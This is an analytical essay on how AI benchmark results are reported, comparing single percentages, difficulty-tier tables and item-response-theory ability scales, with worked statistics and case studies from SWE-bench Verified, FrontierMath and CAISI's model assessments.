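MATH-500 has no wide gap, but its items are concentrated in part of the scale. The AIME items are spread more evenly but leave wide gaps, mostly because the tests are short. If 30 items were placed at random along the scale, the largest gap would average about 0.13, so the AIME 2026 gap is no wider than chance would produce. For HumanEval's 164 items, the average would be about 0.035, and the actual largest gap is nearly five times that. Sun and colleagues correctly reply that a gap can hide progress whatever its cause. But the gap widths are uncertain by about 0.02 to 0.04, enough to move some benchmarks across the 0.10 threshold.

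### Is an even spread the right target?

Sun and colleagues propose an even spread of difficulties as the neutral default when nobody has specified a target, though they do not claim it is always best. They prove that it is the only mix that always preserves the average gap between two models, wherever on the scale the gap arises. But they define that average by weighting all difficulties equally, and the conclusion follows from that choice. If they had given hard items twice the weight, the same argument would favour a mix weighted that way.

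Whether difficulties are evenly spaced also depends on the scale, since even spacing in Rasch units would be uneven in hours of human work. And because each benchmark's scale ends at its own hardest item, a test can look well covered while having nothing difficult enough for the best models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a benchmark's value for comparing those models depends disproportionately on items near the limit of what systems can do. An even spread would use much of the test on items that all the leading models solve. A company choosing a model for routine work instead needs a test that matches the mix of tasks it actually has.

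The difficulty estimates also come from only 12 models. Leaving out any one model changed them little, with correlations of at least 0.91, but this doesn't show that 12 different models would give similar estimates. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* notes that estimates from even tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. When Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models into two random halves, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.992.

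The small number of models also weakens a result that seems to favour the single percentage. On 21 of the 25 benchmarks, the fit with equal discrimination scored better than the fit with unequal discrimination on a standard criterion that penalises complexity. But with only 12 models, there is little data to estimate a separate discrimination for every item, so the simpler fit could score better even if discrimination varied.

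### What filling the gaps achieved

Sun and colleagues also tried to narrow the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing items to a chosen difficulty. They estimated the new items' difficulty from the same 12 models' answers and asked human experts to check the final selection. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 33%, close to the 35% that perfectly placed items would have achieved.

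They then tested whether adding a problem could reveal progress. For each of the three AIME tests, they lightly trained a model to improve near one gap, and ran every problem 32 times before and after training. The gain was not statistically detectable on any of the three original 30-problem tests, but it was detectable on all three once they added one problem in the gap.

Nearly all of the AIME 2026 gain came from the added problem. The average score rose by 0.2 points on the original 30 problems and by 3.4 points on all 31, which means success on the new problem went from 0% to 100%. The same calculation gives rises of about 72 points on the problem added to AIME 2024 and 84 points on the one added to AIME 2025. An item of the right difficulty can reveal a change that the others miss. But one item cannot show whether the model improved across a range of difficulty or only learned to solve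 problems like that one. A fairer test would add several unrelated problems of the same difficulty.

### Ranking models and describing them

Sun and colleagues' results for eight mathematics benchmarks are fairly reassuring about rankings. Sun and colleagues compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks, and found an average correlation of 0.89. Removing items to make the spread of difficulty more even raised the average to 0.93, with more than half of the improvement coming from one benchmark, Minerva-Math. The 12 models differ enormously in size, though, and closely matched models would be harder to rank.

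A ranking's reliability also depends on what is being ranked. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliable rankings are on nine agent benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means perfectly reliable. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, which should hold whatever the scaffold, scored only 0.148 to 0.841, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10. Scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws a similar distinction for ImageNet, an image-recognition test, where models that do better also tend to do better on other image tests, but their error rates do not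 carry over.

A single percentage is therefore enough to rank systems on a fixed test if they took it under the same conditions and their scores differ by more than chance and are not near the floor or ceiling. It is not enough to describe what a model can do, because a reader can work out success rates on easy, medium and hard items from the score only if the reader knows how difficult the items are and the model follows the Rasch curve, which model B does not.

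## The case for reporting scores by difficulty tier

A table with a separate percentage for each tier shows how often a model solves easy, medium and hard items, whether or not the model follows the Rasch curve. Calculating the percentages only requires counting, so most of the work and most of the potential disagreement are in deciding which items belong in which tier.

### How benchmark makers assign tiers

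FrontierMath's tiers are based on expert judgment, while those of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, are based on estimated fixing time. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, with three developers assigned to each task. They estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a fix and write it: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The estimates assume that the developer can find a solution.

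Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that tasks with longer time estimates had larger fixes. The original programmers changed an average of 5 lines of code in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. The estimates may be too short, however. When METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. This is a very small sample, and the engineers may not have known the code.

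Contest ratings have a firmer basis, because they come from what people actually solved. Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, rates contestants and problems on one scale. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating, and in general:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − contestant rating)/400))

The Elo formula is the Rasch curve with about 174 rating points to one unit of ability. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used Elo ratings to sort contest problems into Easy (up to 2000), Medium (above 2000 and up to 3000) and Hard (above 3000). Even with good ratings, a tier can contain problems of very different difficulty. Within Medium, a contestant rated 2500 has a 94% chance of solving a problem rated 2010 and a 6% chance of solving one rated 2990.

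Some benchmark makers define tiers by which items models fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of 642 coding tasks, has a Hard tier of 51 tasks chosen using model failures and a further round of expert audits. This method finds the items that separate current systems, but it is partly circular, because a system whose failures helped define the tier will tend to look worse on it than one whose failures did not.

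### Equal totals, different tiers

Among the systems tested on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Astra solved 46 of the 51 Hard tasks and Gemini solved 30. They solved the same number of the other 591 tasks, so the 31-point gap on the Hard tier shrinks to 2.5 points on the whole benchmark, where a reader could easily dismiss it. Some of the gap may be due to the 50-minute time limit, since 13 of Gemini's runs reached the limit and failed.

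Some models with identical headline scores on SWE-bench Verified provide examples. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 88 results split by estimated fixing time. The six below all come from the same simple scaffold, which only lets the model type commands.

| Model | Headline score | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 h (261) | 1 to 4 h (42) | Over 4 h (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% |
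| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.6% | 87% | 79% | 50% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 84% | 77% | 76% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each solved 398 of the 500 tasks. In the one-to-four-hour tier, Gemini solved 21 of 42 and Claude solved 32. Someone who wanted to delegate long tasks would therefore have had a reason to prefer Claude.

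The table also shows that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5, the success rate rose by 25 points on the shortest tasks and by 76 points on those of one to four hours. Tasks longer than an hour make up only 9% of the benchmark, so they contributed little to the rise in the headline score.

In August 2024 GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best scaffold OpenAI tried. By September 2026 the best models were solving so many that Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new releases. At this level of performance, the tiers no longer order the tasks by difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks estimated to take more than an hour, and its 18 failures were all on tasks with shorter estimates. The results also do not establish that these models can do any four-hour job. Brand and Denain rate the risk of contamination as high, because the code and its fixes have been public for years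 and are probably in the training data.

### A column of zeros

The best-known tiered result in programming comes from LiveCodeBench Pro. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models without tools, with one attempt per problem. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of Easy problems and 53% of Medium ones, but no model solved any Hard ones. A lower setting of o4-mini still solved no Hard problems with ten attempts at each.

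Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence of a large gap between models and the best human programmers, contrary to reports that AI had overtaken them. The gap was real, but the zero is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because a human contestant with the same rating as the model would almost certainly have scored zero too. Zheng and colleagues estimated o4-mini-high's rating at 2116. By the Codeforces formula, a person with that rating has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and less on anything harder.

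They also argue that a rating is better than a pass rate because it rewards a model for solving harder problems, even when two models have the same pass rate. This is true only when the problems differ. For example, o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems on one technique ("two pointers") and 37% on another ("segment trees"), but the second set was so much harder that the lower percentage implied a higher rating, 2495 against 1923. When both models attempt the same problems, the rating depends only on the total solved, because the rating formula is a Rasch model (see the proof in the previous section).

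The zeros are almost certainly out of date. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rating of 2887 in 2026. A contestant with that rating has a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, but only a 3% chance of solving one rated 3500. The comparison with the best humans has also changed. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, while the top human scored 498.27.

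### Small tiers and wide intervals

How much a zero tells us depends on the number of tries. If a model's true success rate on items of some kind is p, and the items are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at a one-sided 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails all 12 items it tries could still have a true success rate as high as 22% on similar items. If it tries only 3 and fails them all, the rate could be as high as 63%. Getting this upper bound below 1% takes 299 tries without a success, which matters when a zero is supposed to reassure people about a dangerous ability. If we care only about the 12 items themselves, there is nothing to estimate, because we already know the model failed them.

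LiveCodeBench Pro's results table gives percentages without counts. Every Easy and Medium score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 71, so the models probably attempted 71 problems in each of those tiers. But a score of 0% on the Hard tier is consistent with any number of problems. If that tier also had 71, the 95% upper bound on the model's true solve rate is 4%, and if it had 12, the bound is 22%.

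The same formula gives a lower bound for perfect scores. Claude Opus 5's 100% on SWE-bench Verified tasks of more than four hours means three out of three, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. With only three tasks, the tier's possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and its ranking of models can contradict their headline scores. Mistral Large 3, with a headline score of 41.4%, solved one of the three tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5, at 76.4%, solved none. It would be better to merge these tasks with the 42 in the next tier down.

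Even with 42 tasks, the scores are imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.6 Flash's 21 successes runs from 36% to 64%, and for Claude Sonnet 5's 32 successes from 61% to 87%. If these two models had been chosen in advance, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only one or two of every hundred comparisons. But the pair was singled out from 88 results because of its gap, so the true difference is probably smaller than the observed one.

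FrontierMath's research-level Tier 4 originally had 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 it did not. Epoch found that this 30-point difference was not statistically significant. Variation between runs adds more noise. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but not the same six.

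Tiers also make selective quotation easier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which introduces a fairly small language model, gives its accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro for the Easy and Medium tiers only. It states this openly, and the omission may have seemed harmless because a small model would probably score close to zero on the missing tier. But anyone who repeats the Medium figure as "the LiveCodeBench Pro score" is making a different claim. Publishing every tier along with the total prevents this by letting readers check that the parts add up.

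### Hard or broken?

The most serious objection to tiers is that broken items in a hard tier are easily mistaken for the limit of what AI can do. An item can go unsolved because it is hard, or because its answer key is wrong, its wording is ambiguous or its grader rejects correct work. Broken items lower a headline score too, but the mistake is easier to make in a hard tier.

Broken items also make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. If 5 of 100 items are broken and can't be solved, a model that solves 20% of the sound items leaves 81 items unsolved, 6% of them broken. A model that solves 90% of the sound items leaves only about 15 unsolved, a third of them broken. Brand and Denain found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified. In mid-2025, the top five systems all failed the same 85 of the 500 tasks. Brand and Denain checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid,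 although they put the error rate for the whole benchmark at only 5% to 10%.

They were deliberately strict, and later results suggest that they overestimated how many tasks were impossible. If 5% to 10% truly were, no model could score 97%. A more troubling possibility is that models may pass faulty tests because they remember the original fix.

Long tasks seem especially likely to be faulty. In OpenAI's screening, roughly 377 of the 1,699 original tasks (about 22%) were estimated to take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 (12%) survived, while about 32% of all tasks passed the screening. A complaint from any one of the three developers was enough to exclude a task, so many of the rejected tasks may have been usable. Still, if a benchmark maker skips screening, the hardest tier will probably contain the most errors.

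Difficulty tiers can help explain why a score changed. GPT-4o's score doubled from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the screened version, but this might only have been because the screened version had a larger share of easy tasks. OpenAI therefore grouped tasks into bands by how long they take to fix and compared success rates within each band. A larger share of easy tasks would raise the overall score but leave the rates within bands unchanged, as apparently happened with SWE-bench Lite. On the screened version, the rates rose within the bands, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

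The best evidence that an item is sound is that a system has solved it. Each of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, including all 51 Hard ones, was solved by at least one leading system. The previous version's grader broke when a model had edited a file that the hidden tests needed. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together lost 44 runs to that fault alone, and none after it was repaired.

### The 2026 correction of FrontierMath

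Epoch AI found the same kinds of fault in FrontierMath, on a much larger scale. At first it found only a few errors. In January 2026 it fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and one with a faulty statement. Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit for the first problem after the fix. Epoch also found a wording mistake in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, which differed from the one its author intended.

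According to Digital Applied (2026), early human reviews had suggested that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Then Epoch used AI to help check the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked them, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. It had addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

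| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings of models stayed similar. We would expect both if most faulty problems had cost every model a point, since such problems lower all the scores and narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. The correction therefore supports the earlier case for using a single percentage to rank models, but it is strong evidence against treating the old percentages as a measure of what models could do.

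Errors in FrontierMath probably explain much of what looked like a limit on models' ability in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that, by October 2025, models had solved 57% of the benchmark's problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that less than 70% was within reach of the models of that time. We now know that only 58% of the problems were free of errors. Some faulty problems may still have been answerable, so the close match between 57% and 58% could be partly a coincidence.

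Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected version, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on the old Tier 4, solving 18 of 48 problems, but the 50-point difference is not all progress. If 19 of the 48 problems were faulty and could not earn a point, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. On that assumption, about half of the difference comes from correcting the benchmark.

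The error rates were similar in the two parts of the benchmark, so faulty problems do not explain why Tier 4 used to look harder than the rest. Tier 4 was no longer harder for Claude Fable 5, which scored 88% by solving 36 of the 41 remaining private problems. The interval runs from 74% to 95%, so the tier could still be modestly harder or easier for that model than the rest. By late September, LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* ranked GPT-6.1 Sol first and listed the best score as 100%. If a model has solved every problem in the tier, few if any fatal errors can remain. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed no further corrections as of 17 November 2026.

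### What a tiered report should contain

Gemini 3.6 Flash's result on SWE-bench Verified can serve as an example to follow. The confidence intervals use Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions and works reasonably well with small samples.

| Estimated fixing time | Tasks | Solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 169 | 87% | 82% to 91% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 207 | 79% | 74% to 84% |
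| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21 | 50% | 36% to 64% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6% to 79% |
| All | 500 | 398 | 79.6% | 76% to 83% |

Three notes belong under the table. The first explains how the makers assigned the tiers, in this case from developers' estimates rather than timed work. The second gives the known error rate, by tier if possible, and how it was found, because a quick review may find errors in 5% of a benchmark's problems where a thorough one finds them in 42%. For SWE-bench Verified, this note would give Brand and Denain's 5% to 10% and add that later scores point to a lower figure. The third counts technical failures separately. When Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the old Tier 4, Epoch marked three problems wrong only because the connection to the model kept failing.

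The last note gives the versions of the benchmark and the test set-up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that in February 2026 Epoch upgraded the scaffold, software environments and limits on how much text a model could use. Models did significantly better as a result, and Epoch's default chart now leaves out all earlier results.

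## The case for an ability scale from item response theory

A tiered report still groups together items of quite different difficulty. With item response theory (IRT), researchers instead use the models' results to estimate each item's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale.

The scale can also be used to compare models that attempted different items. Suppose one model has an ability of 2 and attempts only items of difficulty 2, while another has an ability of 1 and attempts only items of difficulty 0. On the Rasch curve they score 50% and 73%, so the weaker model gets the higher percentage. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports from simulations that simple averages become unreliable when results are sparse and items differ in difficulty, and that an IRT model recovers the true ranking. The simulated data came from the same IRT model, though, so this shows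 how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

### From a table of results to a scale

Estimation starts from the table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a computer has to find both together. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses a standard procedure of this kind:

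1. Choose rough starting values from the raw results.
2. Hold the items fixed and find, for each model, the ability that makes its row of results most probable.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find, for each item, the difficulty that makes its column most probable.
4. Reset the scale to an agreed zero and unit, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

In the Rasch model, step 3 amounts to choosing the difficulty at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and only one solves an item. The item's difficulty is then about 0.8, because the models' chances of success at that difficulty (14%, 31% and 55%) add to one.

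If all three models solve the item, its difficulty has no best estimate, since a lower difficulty always makes the result more probable. The same problem arises when every model fails an item, because a higher difficulty always makes that result more probable. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, left out 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because every text-generating model gave the same answer.

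### Discrimination

The two-parameter model estimates a discrimination as well as a difficulty for each item, whereas the Rasch model assumes that all items have the same discrimination. An AI model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if the item's discrimination is 2, but only a 62% chance if it is 0.5.

This can change a ranking. In the invented example below, models C and D each solve two of four items.

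| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Solved | Solved |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Solved | Failed |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Failed | Solved |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Failed | Failed |
| Ability, Rasch model | | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ability, two-parameter model | | | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The Rasch model does not use the discrimination column and gives models C and D the same ability, the one at which the expected total is two. The two-parameter model weights each item by its discrimination, which makes the total 1.5 for model C and 3 for model D. The estimated ability is the one at which the expected weighted total equals the observed one.

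Model D's advantage comes from the discriminations of the items it solved, not from having solved a harder item. If items 2 and 3 swapped discriminations but kept their difficulties, model C would have an ability of 1.8 and model D only 0.6.

Similar shifts occur with real results. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B, ranked substantially higher on the mathematics test MATH by estimated ability than by accuracy. The paper suggests that accuracy underestimates them. That depends on whether the most discriminating items also best represent mathematical skill, which the estimates alone can't show.

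Discrimination also depends on which models are in the sample. *Joint Estimation* fitted each MMLU subject separately, using thousands of models, most of them from an older public leaderboard. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, so solving them added nothing to a model's estimated ability. In high school government and politics, only 5 of 193 did. The mathematics questions were very hard for these models, and many of the correct answers were probably guesses, which would explain why success was so weakly related to ability. The same questions might discriminate well in a sample of stronger models. This is a drawback for reporting partial progress, because the first model to solve some very hard items may get little credit for them until other models can solve them too.

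### Guessing and ceilings

Two further parameters set a floor and a ceiling for each item's curve. With ability θ, difficulty b, discrimination a, floor c and ceiling d, the full four-parameter model is:

P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, the guessing parameter c is usually near 0.25. If such a question has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty three units above a model's ability, the model has about a 29% chance of answering correctly, and about five in six of those correct answers would be guesses.

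The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely able model gets the mark. It should be close to 1 for a sound item, but it can be close to 0 if the answer key is wrong.

### Items near a model's ability

An item tells us most about a model when the result is hard to predict. In the two-parameter model, the information an item provides is:

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 1 provides the most information about a model's ability, 0.25, when the model has a 50% chance of success. At a 95% chance, it provides only about 0.048, so between five and six such items provide as much information as one item at 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√ΣI, where ΣI is the total information from all the items.

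On the invented 400-item benchmark, model A has an ability of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.13. The 100 hard items provide only 5% of the information about its ability, because model A was nearly certain to fail them. For a model with an ability of 7, the standard error on the same items is 0.41. The ability estimate is very uncertain when a model scores near 100%, even though the percentage looks precise.

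Choosing informative items can therefore make a test shorter without making it worse. Zhou and colleagues selected 1,000 items from their collection of 41,871 and compared the ranking of strong models on those items with one based on people's preferences. Only one of the 21 pairs of models was in a different order, compared with eight when they used all the items. The correlations they report imply that this comparison involved seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Selecting items by discrimination alone worked badly because the selected items mainly separated strong models from weak ones, and the strong models' scores barely differed.

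### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government uses an ability scale to compare American and Chinese models. In April 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains and combined the results with a one-parameter item response model, also called the Rasch model. It chose this model because it was simple and predicted results well.

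CAISI reports abilities as Elo-style ratings, where each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. The table shows three of the four models CAISI listed.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
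| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Estimated rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, and it beats Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. Yet its rating is 460 points below GPT-5.5's, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released roughly eight months earlier.

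Part of the contrast comes from the percentages. Even the widest gap in the table, on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, is only a fivefold difference in odds. Averaging over items of mixed difficulty compresses such differences. On the invented benchmark, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds on each item by 2.7 but only doubles the odds for the benchmark as a whole, raising the score from 50% to 67%. The models also score close to the maximum on the mathematics tests, so these tests can hardly separate them.

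The gap between models also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI weighted the domains equally, then weighted the benchmarks equally within each domain. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, the single cyber benchmark would have three times the weight of each mathematics test. Simple averages of the nine percentages are 87% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for DeepSeek, a gap of 14 points before rounding. Weighting the domains equally widens the gap to 20 points. Equal domain weights are reasonable, since otherwise adding another mathematics test would make mathematics count for more. But choosing them requires a judgment about what matters, which a statistical model can't provide.

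Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large difference in ratings to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Those three would carry half the total weight under the same nine-benchmark weighting. PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, is private to CAISI. DeepSeek attempted only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, and CAISI used the IRT fit to estimate its results on the rest, so the 32% is partly a prediction.

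Other benchmarks give shorter lags. Brand and Lambert note that open models have trailed closed ones by three to seven months on Epoch AI's index, which uses a similar statistical model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which guards against selective reporting, but people can still disagree about which benchmarks it should have included.

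CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) kept the method but added a separate scale for cyber ability. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on the overall scale and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the cyber scale. A reader who used the overall scale to judge its hacking ability would have matched it to a model about two months too old.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

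CAISI fitted its scale to individual tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses only the headline scores of whole benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)))

Cₘ is the capability of model m, Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b, and αᵦ is the benchmark's slope, which is equivalent to discrimination. The formula treats each benchmark as one item with a partial mark. A score of 25% on FrontierMath therefore enters the calculation as 0.25, and the ECI, like the headline score, does not show which quarter of the problems the model solved.

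The slope partly reflects how widely a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes an increase of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of ten percentage points therefore means much more progress on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and the ECI accounts for this.

The main advantage of an ability scale is that it can combine results from models that took different tests. The data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contained 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Overlaps in which benchmarks the models took connect old models to new ones that never took the same test. These connections are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, which, according to *A Rosetta Stone*, causes their difficulty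 to be somewhat overestimated.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's score can shift when new results arrive for other models, and that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. Like CAISI's overall scale, the index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which *A Rosetta Stone* describes as a simplification.

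### Auditing benchmarks

IRT can also reveal problems with test items. Zhou and colleagues fitted the four-parameter model to 11 benchmarks and found that none did well on every measure of quality. Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, ranked first overall but ninth for the ceiling parameter. TheoremQA and GPQA-Diamond, two science tests, also had low ceilings, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to vague or overly broad questions. Some items had unusually high floors, a possible sign that models had seen the answers in training.

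These results come from only 12 models, so Zhou and colleagues estimated four numbers for each item from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. They checked the estimates by refitting them on random subsets of the items, and the correlations with the full fit ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. Because this check changed only the items, it does not show whether 12 other models would have produced the same difficulties.

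Land and Bikel used 114 models to look for wrong answer keys among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. After estimating the models' abilities, they fitted a curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the official answer, which suggests that it is wrong. In one flagged item, the response marked correct was about Japanese business etiquette and said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

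GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal to be mislabelled. It combined the opinions of several strong models, so this figure partly measures agreement among strong models. A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%. Most of the signal therefore comes from that disagreement, and the IRT calculation adds a modest improvement.

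The same fit revealed a suspicious pattern in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that other developers can use to score answers during training. It agreed with the wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

Such audits need some variation in the answers. If every model fails a research problem, IRT can't distinguish a broken problem from a sound one that is too hard, so it could not have replaced the human checking that FrontierMath's hardest tier needed.

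### Too few models, and too much alike

IRT was designed for exams with perhaps a hundred questions and thousands of test takers. AI benchmarks often have many more items than models. *Joint Estimation* found in simulations that errors in the item estimates fall with the square root of the number of models, while errors in the ability estimates fall with the square root of the number of items. Adding thousands of items therefore does little to improve difficulty estimates based on a dozen models. Repeated runs of the same model don't count as additional test takers.

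Estimates of item difficulty can have large errors even in the best case, where we already know every model's ability and all of them equal the difficulty of the Rasch item being estimated. The standard error of that item's difficulty is then 2/√N, where N is the number of models. It is 0.58 for 12 models, 0.34 for 35, 0.19 for 114 and 0.06 for 1,000. With 12 models, a 95% interval is wider than the two units between neighbouring tiers on the invented benchmark.

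Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of the problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial results for which the true values were known, and checked how well IRT recovered those values. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they varied the data, used three common IRT models and compared four estimation methods.

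None of the four methods worked well in every case. The classical ones could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The ones that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. The abilities of real AI models often don't follow one, because a few leading systems form one cluster and many small open models form another. One of the four methods was a neural network of the kind Zhou and colleagues used, so the finding is directly relevant to their audit of 11 benchmarks with 12 models.

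Adding more models helps less if they are closely related. Public leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of the same few systems, and these copies tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found that some leaderboard items also depend on one another, even after allowing for ability. This can happen when two questions are about the same passage. Standard IRT counts dependent items as separate evidence, which makes the error bars too narrow.

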